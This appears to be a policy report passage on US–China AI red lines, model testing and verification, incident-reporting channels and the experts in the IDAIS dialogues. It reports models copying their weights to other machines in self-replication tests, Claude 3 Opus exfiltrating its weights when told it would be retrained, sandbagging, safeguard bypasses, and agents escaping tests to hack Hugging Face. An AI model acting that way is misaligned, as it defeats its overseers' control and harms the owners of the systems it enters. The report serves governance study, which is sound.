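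If the line were at 20 percent, GPT-5.4 would cross it by the first measure but not by the second. The second measure has some merit because it counts refusals, and a model that refuses is safer to release. For open models, though, the first measure is more prudent. The Qwen models refused inconsistently, depending on how the researchers described the task, and anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

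Another problem of definition is that the Beijing red line arguably doesn't cover a powerful model that installs a weaker one on someone else's computer, though most people would find this alarming. The line covers exact copies and new systems of "similar or greater abilities". Claude and GPT-5.4 copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own.

The wording of an agreed test would have to settle all of this. For example, two governments could agree that a model crosses the line if, on an isolated network and with no help after the first instruction, it breaks into a computer and starts a working copy of itself there in more than 1 percent of trials. The limit would need to be about that low, because a model with a 1 percent chance of success has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. If the model failed in all of 300 trials, testers could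 be 95 percent confident that its success rate was below 1 percent, by the same arithmetic as for re-running segments of a training run. At two hours and eight chips per trial, the test would take 4,800 chip-hours, or less than $10,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so cost would not be the obstacle.

### Why rivals can't easily test each other's models

The first obstacle is access to the weights. The Fudan team tested open models because a "copy" of a closed one would still depend on the company's server, which the company could switch off. To run the full test on a closed American model, Chinese inspectors would need its weights. A trusted cluster, as proposed for checking training runs, could keep the weights secret, but the inspectors would need to see detailed records as well as a "pass" or "fail", to rule out that the model failed to copy itself because the test was badly configured.

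The content of the tests is also sensitive, because a good test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon contains knowledge about such weapons. Publishing the questions would spread that knowledge and let developers train their models to do badly on them. But if the questions stay secret, the country whose model is being tested can't judge whether the test is fair. Even with tests of self-replication, Pan and colleagues complained that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported low risk without publishing enough detail about their test software for others to repeat the tests.

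Politics makes this worse. Dong, the Tsinghua scholar who wants tamper-evident records of what models do, complains that American institutions write most of the standards used to judge American models, and that access to the most advanced models depends on geopolitical alignment. If the Chinese government shared this view, it would have little reason to accept the result of an American test.

The system people use can also differ from the model that inspectors tested. Developers surround a model with software that lets it browse, run programs and plan, and they can improve this software without changing the model. When the AI Security Institute improved the software around one leading model, the model's score on a set of cyberattack tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. Even if inspectors confirmed that a company was using the same weights they had tested, their result might no longer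 hold after an update to the surrounding software. Safeguards can also be bypassed, and the institute has found a general way around those of every system it has tested.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. The institute tracks "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it could, but reports only limited evidence of this outside controlled experiments. The results of propensity tests also depend heavily on the circumstances. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied its own weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate was 0.5 percent without those documents.

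If a model crosses a red line once in a test, that proves it can, but repeated failures to cross the line don't prove that it can't. A government could therefore use a test to accuse its rival more easily than to reassure it.

It is also unclear who would run joint tests. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, proposed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 that an international network, perhaps including national AI safety institutes, should watch for models approaching red lines. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from a Geneva security-policy centre, describes American, Chinese, European and Emirati approaches as converging on tests for the same four dangers before a model's release. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that neither Washington nor Beijing has a settled system for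 connecting technical evaluation to political decisions, so each would first have to decide which of its agencies was responsible.

### After a model crosses a line

In the summer of 2026, AI agents exceeded the limits of tests at several organisations. The best known were the OpenAI agents that escaped and hacked Hugging Face. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled cyber evaluations. According to Dong, these actions caused no known harm.

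It is hard to say whether these agents crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks. Their harmless actions did not cause "serious financial losses", but the line forbids the ability to cause such losses, and an agent that gets into a real system may well have that ability. A Shanghai-style line on actions would be easier to apply if it named the action. "No AI agent may enter a computer system without its owner's permission" would cover the Hugging Face hack regardless of the damage. Negotiators would still have to decide how to treat an agent that was told by its testers to attack one target but attacked another.

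No government could treat these incidents as violations of an international red line, because governments had not agreed on one that covered them. In the official response on record, California concluded that the Hugging Face hack didn't even meet the reporting threshold in its law. *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026), an article by the deputy director of Tsinghua CISS on the planned US–China talks, mentions the growing number of incidents as background. The two governments then announced an incident channel, which suggests that they saw such events more as accidents than as offences.

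The Beijing statement says little about what should happen after a red line is crossed. The "levers" it proposed for governments to use over dangerous models could work for a closed model on a company's servers. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and the Fudan tests used only such models. If Pan and colleagues were right when they announced in 2024 that AI had crossed the line, it was already too late to enforce it.

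Companies that had adopted a similar line have since relaxed it. Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up releases. These changes may be reasonable, because the ability to self-replicate is less worrying in a model that almost never tries to. But a line no longer works as a prohibition if developers can redraw it as their models approach it.

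Governments would do better to agree on the consequences of crossing a red line before a model crosses it. Afterwards, the government whose company built the model has a strong incentive to argue that the test was unfair. Tse suggested response protocols that would take effect at set thresholds, for example by requiring more safety research.

### Vague lines and unprovable ones

Some of the most precise criticism of the red lines comes from their supporters. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a 2025 article on the OECD's AI site, asks how to test for power seeking. Answering a question persuasively might count as gaining influence, and so might obtaining more computing power for a user's harmless goal. The article suggests forbidding actions that leave a system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This wording is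 better than "unduly", but it might still forbid an assistant from installing a useful program.

The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports similar worries about self-improvement from a London workshop in December 2025, attended by 76 experts from 16 countries. Some participants pointed out that companies already use AI to train and improve AI, so any limit would look arbitrary. Others expected governments to claim national security exemptions by arguing that their country had to win the race. Participants also thought that a universal red line on loss of control would need coordination between the United States and China.

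Supporters reply that definitions can improve with use. The OECD article recommends describing one case that is clearly acceptable and one that clearly isn't, then working through examples to narrow the grey area between them. Courts clarify words like "reasonable" in much the same way, but both parties in a court case must obey the judge, and no judge has that authority over the United States and China on AI.

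A harder objection is that developers could not prove compliance even if the line were perfectly clear. The article says the makers of today's language models probably cannot prove that their systems would never cross a red line, because nobody understands the models well enough. It argues that governments should set the standard anyway, as nuclear regulators do when they require a very low risk of accidents whether or not the operator yet knows how to achieve it. If governments applied this strictly, however, they would have to halt development of the most advanced AI until researchers understood the models well enough to prove compliance. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown any willingness to do so.

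Dong proposes a way to make progress without waiting for trust or perfect proof. Independent testers would run tests that others could repeat, before and after a model's release, and the results would replace the developer's own assurances. Rivals would design the checks together, each assuming that the other might cheat. Dong concedes that people will still argue over where to draw the lines and where the test data come from.

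This approach suits red lines about actions better than red lines about abilities. A tamper-evident record can prove whether a model broke into a particular system last week, and would expose a company that lied about it. It can't show how the model would act in a new situation. Dong's proposal therefore protects better against dishonest developers than against deceptive models, which is still useful when two governments mainly distrust each other.

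### The Global Call and its deadline

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the most prominent campaign for these ideas, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They launched it on 22 September 2025, around the opening of the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign's *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA* lists more than 300 prominent supporters, including all four founders of IDAIS, OpenAI's chief scientist and about a dozen Nobel and Turing laureates.

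The Global Call for AI Red Lines doesn't endorse any specific line. In its answers to common questions, it gives examples and leaves the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". One example, which the campaign credits to Chinese and American scientists, would forbid systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Another would forbid AI systems that people can't shut down immediately after losing control of them. The cyberattack example, which is more detailed than the Beijing line, covers agents that find and exploit unknown security flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Someone would still have to measure whether an agent is that fast.

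The campaign's timetable was less ambitious than its headline, since it aimed only to begin the process of reaching an agreement. The campaign hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define them further at UN talks in Geneva in July. It hoped that by the end of the year, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them.

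The campaign's reported progress consists mainly of meetings. Its organisers have spoken to diplomats from over 20 countries and held six workshops in five countries. In early December 2026, less than four weeks before its deadline, there was no sign of the agreement it had asked for. Unlike the cyberspace commission, the Global Call had not given governments a finished text to copy.

### What governments adopted, and whether IDAIS was the cause

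Governments have accepted that there should be limits but have mostly not specified them. In May 2024, ten weeks after the Beijing meeting, 27 governments and the European Union agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds for unacceptable risk, as Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reported. China was not among them. Leading AI companies also pledged to set their own thresholds.

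IDAIS is unlikely to have been the source. The Asilomar AI Principles, which thousands of researchers and others endorsed in 2017, had already singled out systems that improve or replicate themselves. Anthropic published its first policy with a threshold for autonomous replication in September 2023, before IDAIS first met. The Beijing scientists contributed by getting prominent Chinese and Western scientists to sign the same list.

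The dialogues' influence is more plausible in China. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks and tested 18 models against it. The framework sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication, among other things. The laboratory was a partner in that month's IDAIS meeting, and its researchers had signed the Venice statement. No other institution has come as close to turning the Beijing list into working tests. But the framework is a laboratory guideline with no legal force, and the two groups also knew the American companies' frameworks, which cover many of the same dangers.

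Two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which advises the government and helps set standards, also signed the Shanghai statement, according to the list published by IDAIS. They would be well placed to bring its ideas into official policy. Days later, a new version of CAICT's voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies came out that mentioned risks in "frontier fields". Concordia AI noted that the new version didn't define those risks. The statement probably didn't cause the revision, which came too soon after the meeting.

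Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) treats the remark as evidence of China's willingness to cooperate. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among China specialists published at Stanford, describes it as his first known mention of this risk from AI. The *Forum* also gives a reason to doubt that he meant what AI safety researchers mean, which is that a party journal had just used "human control" in a broader sense that included preserving human judgement. Neither his remark nor the WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), which asks that AI "always remains under human control", specifies what a tester should look for.

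International contacts may have helped make such language acceptable in Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese experts' involvement in events abroad had made AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China. Its examples are the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which governments attended, and a public letter on the risk of extinction from AI. The passage doesn't mention IDAIS.

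## Emergency agreements and incident channels

Governments that can't agree on which AI behaviour to forbid may still agree to warn each other when something goes wrong. A warning system doesn't limit what either country's companies build, and a government can use it without accusing anyone. In Venice in September 2024, the IDAIS scientists asked for emergency preparations. Two years later the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for such warnings, but by early December 2026 neither had explained how it would work.

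### What the Venice scientists asked for

The scientists wanted states to start preparing for advanced AI without first agreeing on when it would arrive. In the text that Gardels printed, they proposed an international body that would bring national AI safety authorities together from the start. Its minimum measures would include registration, disclosures and tripwires. A tripwire is presumably a warning sign, set in advance, that requires somebody to act, such as a test result that requires a developer to stop training. Later the body could enforce national rules, for example by making access to markets depend on compliance.

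Incident reporting and contingency plans appear in a separate sentence, as measures for "experts and safety authorities" to establish. A state could therefore adopt the whole minimum set without promising to tell another country about an accident. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, describes a different arrangement, in which the national authorities commit to incident reporting and contingency plans along with the other measures. It does not mention an international body. This arrangement would be easier to start because existing agencies could carry it out without founding an organisation, but the announcement is the organisers' summary, not the text that the scientists signed.

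Neither version defines an incident or specifies whether a developer's report should reach foreign governments, how quickly it should reach them, or what a contingency plan should contain. An official who wanted to carry out this part of the statement would have to design nearly all of it.

### More detailed designs

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, have done much of that work. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, defines an incident as a "discrete event" in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. The channel would be voluntary and would carry technical facts, but not intelligence or discussion of blame. The two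 governments would deal with "clearly adversarial" acts by a state outside this channel.

Elmgren and Koh also suggest that the State Department could take the calls on the American side, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department already runs a nuclear risk centre linked to Moscow. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator, could take the calls. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels are especially likely to disrupt military contacts.

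Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a larger arrangement, a standing dialogue in which the two countries would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. Its civilian and military subgroups would include people from industry. The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. China cancelled those talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in 2024. The precedent suggests that such a dialogue can survive a break but may be unavailable when relations are at their worst.

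Chinese scholars made similar proposals around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, in writings collected by Concordia AI. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS called for communication mechanisms for AI incidents and for joint exercises. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted incident reporting and early warning, but said China would not accept being "folded passively" into procedures that the United States had written alone. In September, Xiao suggested in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) starting with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could grow into something more formal.

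A proposal for a dedicated hotline between the US and Chinese militaries came out of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) attributes it to Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan, a participant, who feared that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity and that the other would mistake the response for an attack.

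| Design | Which events it covers | Who would talk |
|---|---|---|
| Venice statement | "Incidents", with no definition | National AI safety authorities |
| Elmgren and Koh | Sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response | State Department and CAISI; Chinese foreign ministry and Cyberspace Administration |
| Godek and Elmgren | For the two governments to define together | A coordinating group with civilian and military subgroups |
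| Xiao | Major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by leading models, serious cyber events, infrastructure failures and newly found vulnerabilities | Contact points in "relevant agencies" |
| Jiang | Unusual AI operations that could look like attacks | The two armed forces |

The definitions would not always cover the same incidents. Xiao's list would cover the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, because the agents behaved unexpectedly. Elmgren and Koh's definition probably wouldn't, because the hack didn't require a large-scale emergency response. Xiao's inclusion of vulnerabilities may be too ambitious. Each government would be asked to tell its main rival about flaws that its own intelligence agencies might be using, and governments left a milder promise of that kind out of the Paris Call.

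### One accident, step by step

Suppose an American company is testing a hacking agent on a network it believes is isolated. A wrong setting leaves a connection to the internet open, as happened in several tests in 2026. At two in the morning in Beijing, the agent gets into a Chinese power company's control system and changes settings, and half a million homes lose electricity. Nobody in Washington ordered this or knows about it.

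The power company's engineers notice first, but they can see only that an intruder has changed the settings. The evidence that the intruder was an AI agent, and whose agent it was, is in the American company's records. That company's staff have to find the evidence and then decide whether to tell their government. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that US oversight of AI companies is largely voluntary, and that some of the year's break-ins came to light only because companies reported them. Nuclear channels avoid this problem because the government that sends the message also controls the missiles. The published terms of the US–China channel set no deadline for a company to inform its own government.

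Next, officials have to decide whether the blackout counts as an incident. It would probably meet Elmgren and Koh's definition. But Chinese officials who suspected an attack might think the channel was the wrong place to raise it, even though that suspicion is the best reason to use it. The word "clearly" in "clearly adversarial" should keep doubtful cases within the channel's scope, provided both governments read it that way. No text specifies what happens if one government calls the event an accident and the other calls it an attack.

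A misreading could have severe consequences. Al-Sayed notes that an agent might also get into military networks that carry both conventional and nuclear communications. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests that Washington might consider a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects.

By morning the company has told the US government. If American officials call the Chinese government, they admit that an American product caused the blackout and that it can break into the Chinese grid. If they wait, Chinese investigators may trace the intrusion to American servers first. Elmgren and Koh report that a call on the existing military line, the Defense Telephone Link, requires 48 hours' notice. That would be too slow, since a model in Palisade's test spread through four countries in under three hours. Jiang has suggested that the caller might say the operation was accidental,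 unauthorised or still under investigation. No text requires the other government to acknowledge the message, or to refrain from retaliating while it checks.

Reassurance alone wouldn't tell Beijing much, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Suppose Chinese officials begin by thinking that an attack and an accident are equally likely, and that Washington would send the message after 90 percent of accidents and 80 percent of attacks. The chance of an attack, given the message, is then

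0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 47%

so the call has hardly changed their minds. Now suppose that Washington also sends the information that the engineers need to find the agent and shut it out. It might do this after 60 percent of accidents but only 5 percent of attacks, since doing so would ruin the attack. The chance falls to

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.6) ≈ 8%

The figures are invented, but the reasoning holds for any message that an attacker would be reluctant to send.

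An honest government might also be reluctant to send it. The agent's records would show which software flaws it had used, and American spies might want to keep using those flaws. Chinese records would show how the grid's defences had failed. Elmgren and Koh would allow technical facts through the channel, and they suggest basing a standard form on existing ones, such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents. But nobody has settled what the form must include or whether the company could refuse to hand over its records.

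The agent may still be running. The company can cut off a closed model on its own servers, but not an open one that the agent has installed on machines in China. Chinese hackers might also try to disable the American servers, and Washington could mistake the attempt for retaliation. The Venice scientists wanted contingency plans for such moments, but no published plan covers what either country may do to the other's computers in an emergency. Xiao mentions one case of foreign help, in which defenders used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai to help contain the agent in the Hugging Face hack. But anyone can download an open model, so this didn't require the two governments to cooperate.

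Weeks later, both sides would want to know why the connection was open. Godek and Elmgren's dialogue includes follow-up reviews, but the official texts don't, and none of the designs specifies whether the company would pay compensation or have to change its testing. Al-Sayed worries that a channel between states could hide failures that are the developer's responsibility, and Washington and Beijing might well prefer to close the matter quietly.

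The equipment for all this exists, since governments have exchanged urgent messages for decades. But they lack a reliable way to get the facts from companies to the officials who would send those messages. A government also can't tell from the channel whether another is using it honestly, because an unreported incident looks the same as no incident.

### The record of US–China crisis lines

The first call in an emergency is useful only if someone answers. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered in May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, by mistake according to the US government. Calls also went unanswered in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused American calls about a Chinese balloon that had flown over the United States.

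The embassy bombing closely resembles the imagined blackout. The United States had caused the damage and wanted to explain that it was an accident, but China wouldn't take the call. China also didn't answer in 2023, when the roles were reversed.

AsiaOne quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whose explanation is that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer". If she is right, the IAPS design has a weakness, because it would send messages to Chinese technical staff without first passing them up the political chain, and junior officials might be afraid to reply.

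The main argument on the other side comes from Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS, who told Lim and Kok that the two countries can have a notification system without first trusting each other, as long as they recognise that they share vulnerabilities. Brookings similarly describes its Track II dialogue with Tsinghua as sustained by "mutual interest, not mutual trust". George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, disagrees and expects substantive progress only after trust has grown.

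Sun is probably right about setting up a channel, since Washington and Moscow set up theirs while they were enemies. But the US–China lines failed after they were set up, because China chose not to use them. Silence let Chinese leaders show anger and gave them time to think. They would have the same reasons to stay silent after an AI accident, unless they needed information from the Americans to stop the damage. They had no such need in 1999, because the bombs had already fallen.

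The channel's design could also help. The American and Russian Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, set up under a 1987 agreement, exchange short formatted messages around the clock. A duty officer can acknowledge such a message without taking a position on it, which might suit the Chinese system better than a telephone call. However, arms control treaties gave those centres regular traffic. The United States and China have no AI treaty, so they would need to invent routine messages to keep their staff in practice, as Elmgren and Koh recommend.

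Elmgren and Koh also mention an American fear that Beijing would demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They think Beijing would be less likely to do so if it felt equally exposed to the danger. China's 2025 national emergency plan offers some sign that Beijing does feel this way, as it puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

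### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The channel emerged slowly from the official talks. After Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Its short statement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), doesn't mention incidents.

Brookings contrasts two views from outside government on how much the dialogue should attempt. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thought the talks could set up a "crisis management mechanism".

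The governments moved towards Triolo's option. At talks in New York on 20 September, Scott Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that Bessent presented this as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty. The US kept chip export controls, the subject Beijing most wanted to discuss, out of the talks. The Chinese account of the meeting listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the proposal.

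Less than a week later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their statements together. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to exchange views on risks and benefits, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council used almost identical sentences, but with "AI" in place of "SI". Officials had evidently negotiated the text, although they hadn't agreed on what to call the technology. Both governments said the next exchange would take place in November.

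*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares these steps to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary ways for rivals to avoid misunderstandings. Lonergan notes that the current steps include no enforcement or verification and don't restrain either country's AI. This helps explain why the two governments could agree so quickly.

Bessent described the plan again on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. According to a syndicated report on ChinaTechNews.com, he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not cover who would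 staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either government should do after an alert.

The leaders then went to Shenzhen for a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. On 19 November, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation", which fits better with other reports. One of these, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), contrasts his position with Xi's call for the two countries to address security risks together.

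At least while Trump is president, his objection rules out the Venice idea of an international body that makes states adopt minimum safety measures, but not the incident channel, which doesn't regulate anything. The governments have therefore taken up one part of the emergency proposal, communication about incidents, without the institution or contingency plans.

It is unclear whether the November talks took place. Bessent announced after the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, so AI did come up there, and the governments may count this as the promised exchange. But by 5 December neither had announced a separate session of the dialogue. By contrast, the Chinese commerce ministry publicly confirmed that the new US–China Board of Trade had met by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,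 tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The governments have promised to build an incident channel but have not yet named the people who will answer it or the events that qualify for its use.

### Did unofficial dialogues supply the idea?

The unofficial proposals came early enough to have influenced the official ones. The Venice scientists asked for incident reporting two years before the agreement. In July 2025, Concordia AI, Carnegie and others held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination. Jiang published his hotline proposal less than two weeks before Bessent made his. AsiaOne also describes the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue as one "whose work helps inform official discussions".

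But the official channel doesn't closely match the unofficial proposals. The Venice plan was for many countries, while the official channel is for two. Jiang wanted a line between armed forces, while Bessent, a Treasury secretary, proposed a notification system without saying that the military would run it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments separately agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. Three days before Bessent's offer, AsiaOne reported that neither government had publicly endorsed the Brookings–Tsinghua proposals.

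Many other people had the same idea, and none of the three proposals below needed a Track II meeting. Before the May summit, Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* quoted Kyle Chan of Brookings calling for official channels on AI risks and for sharing limited information about incidents. Elmgren and Koh published their design after that summit. The Center for American Progress put an "AI red phone" first on its list of aims for September.

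Nuclear history is the simplest source. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to notify each other of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk starting a war. Jiang's three cases for an AI hotline, as AsiaOne paraphrases them, are nearly the same as those three kinds of incident. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk centres for warnings about cyber incidents as well. American officials therefore had a working model in the State Department that their government had already extended from missiles to computers. Berkowitz noted that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" when it was announced.

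Dialogues might still have made the idea acceptable in Beijing. Scholars at Tsinghua and Fudan had been publicly calling for incident communication since May, so Chinese officials could accept Bessent's offer in September without seeming to adopt a purely American scheme. If meetings with Americans helped persuade those scholars, the dialogues deserve some credit. China's quick reply is consistent with this account, but it is equally consistent with a government accepting a promise that required almost nothing of it.

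The operating rules may provide better evidence, if the governments publish any. The phrase "bilateral communication channel" is too common to trace to a particular source, but a definition limited to events that need "an urgent large-scale response", or Xiao's list of five kinds of event, would be much harder to explain as coincidence.

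## Which experts take part and which are missing

Few participants in IDAIS, the best known AI dialogue, have experience writing the kind of operating rules that an incident channel, or any agreement that goes further, will need. This is easy to check because IDAIS publishes signatories' names and usually their jobs. Its first four statements, from Oxford in 2023 to Shanghai in 2025, carry 106 signatures from 58 people.

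### The signatories by occupation

| Main occupation | Signers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists, nearly all in AI or computer science | 27 | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao |
| Scholars and think-tank staff working on governance, law or policy | 12 | Xue Lan, Gillian Hadfield, Robert Trager |
| Heads of AI safety non-profits | 5 | Fynn Heide, Brian Tse |
| Staff of governments, international organisations, state institutes and standards bodies | 5 | Ong Chen Hui, Wei Kai |
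| Company founders, chief executives and investors | 4 | Zhang Peng |
| Former diplomats and heads of state | 3 | Fu Ying, Dan Baer, Mary Robinson |
| Arms control or inspection specialists | 0 | |
| Chip engineers | 0 | |
| Industry security staff | 0 | |
| Unclassified | 2 | |

Each person counts once, under the main job in the title IDAIS prints beside their name. Professors, laboratory researchers and heads of research institutes count as scientists. Four people have no printed title. Fu Ying and Dan Baer, who was US ambassador to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), are well known as former diplomats. The other two remain unclassified.

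Some of these choices are debatable. Adam Gleave and Dan Hendrycks, counted here as non-profit heads, trained as machine-learning researchers, and moving them to the first row would raise it to 29. IDAIS also has a second set of lists, which differs from the first on which meetings three people signed at, but the total is 58 either way.

A bigger problem is that a job title doesn't show everything a person knows. Baer has been closer to arms control than the zero in the table suggests, because the OSCE deals with agreements on conventional forces in Europe. Dawn Song and Ed Felten are known for research on computer security. In 1982 Yao showed how two parties can compute a joint result without revealing their data to each other, which is close to what inspectors of a secret AI model would need. The zeros mean only that nobody on the lists has one of these specialities as a main job. The lists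 may also miss specialists the drafters consulted, such as chip engineers, and people who attended a meeting without signing.

The number of scientists stayed at 13 while the total number of signers rose from 19 at Oxford to 32 in Shanghai. The growth came from policy researchers, non-profits, companies and state institutes, and three specialities still have no signers. Four signers work for Zhipu AI, ByteDance and Stepfun, which develop large models in China, but only one, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, works for a leading American developer.

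The count stops before the London meeting of April 2026, which may have drawn a different group because its subjects were cyberattacks and biology. Parts of the London text, which Tsinghua AIR printed in full, are based on existing professional practice. The signers asked governments to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and to create tiers of oversight for AI like the safety levels that biologists use for laboratories. These requests are easier to act on than a ban on "unduly" seeking power, but each country would carry them out at home, and they include no way for other countries to check that it has.

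### What the missing specialists would add

The scientists who met in Venice wrote that outside auditors should have "sufficient access to developers' staff, systems and records". Four kinds of specialist would each find a different gap in that proposal.

A treaty drafter would start with the word "sufficient". She might write that an operator must produce a specified record within 48 hours, and that failing to do so without an agreed excuse is itself a violation. This helps because a cheating government will rarely hand over the proof. Inspectors can show that an operator refused to produce a log even if they never find a secret training run.

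An inspector would plan the visit. The two sides need to agree on how much notice the host gets, who escorts the visitors, what instruments they may carry, and what happens when the host says a room is military. The Americans on the *Slava* gained extra measuring time by calling it setup, but that worked once, with a tolerant host. Good procedures can also make new agreements possible. Harack and colleagues say that new ways of verifying missiles widened the political options near the end of the Cold War and led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

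A chip engineer would ask which records AI chips already provide. A modern AI chip can report its temperature, power use and memory errors, but it doesn't normally keep a history of the models it has run. The engineer could say whether a software update would add that history or whether it would require a new generation of chips. Without that advice, negotiators might demand a record that no chip can produce, or accept a weaker one than chips could provide.

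A security specialist would assume that the operator is cheating. They would ask whether its staff could alter the logs before the auditors arrive, hand over last month's logs with new dates, or move a forbidden project to a machine that the auditors don't know about. Companies pay people to examine their own systems this way, and an agreement between rivals needs the same scrutiny before anyone signs it.

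AI scientists can answer some of these questions, especially those about what a model might do, but the answers depend on one another. If the engineer finds that a chip can't keep a certain record, the drafter has to define the violation differently and the inspector has to look for something else.

### What former negotiators think of the agenda

Former negotiators could also help judge what Beijing might accept. In Kimmel's poll, seven former US officials were less hopeful about government talks on AI than six people from the Track II and AI safety communities. The officials had taken part in US–China dialogues under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. Everyone gave each of the twelve topics two scores from 1 to 5, one for feasibility (the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress) and one for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

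The officials gave only nuclear risk and the repair of open-source software better than even odds. The other group also thought the topics more urgent than the officials did. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four areas scored highest: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state groups; and nuclear risk. Governments could begin work on any of these without letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

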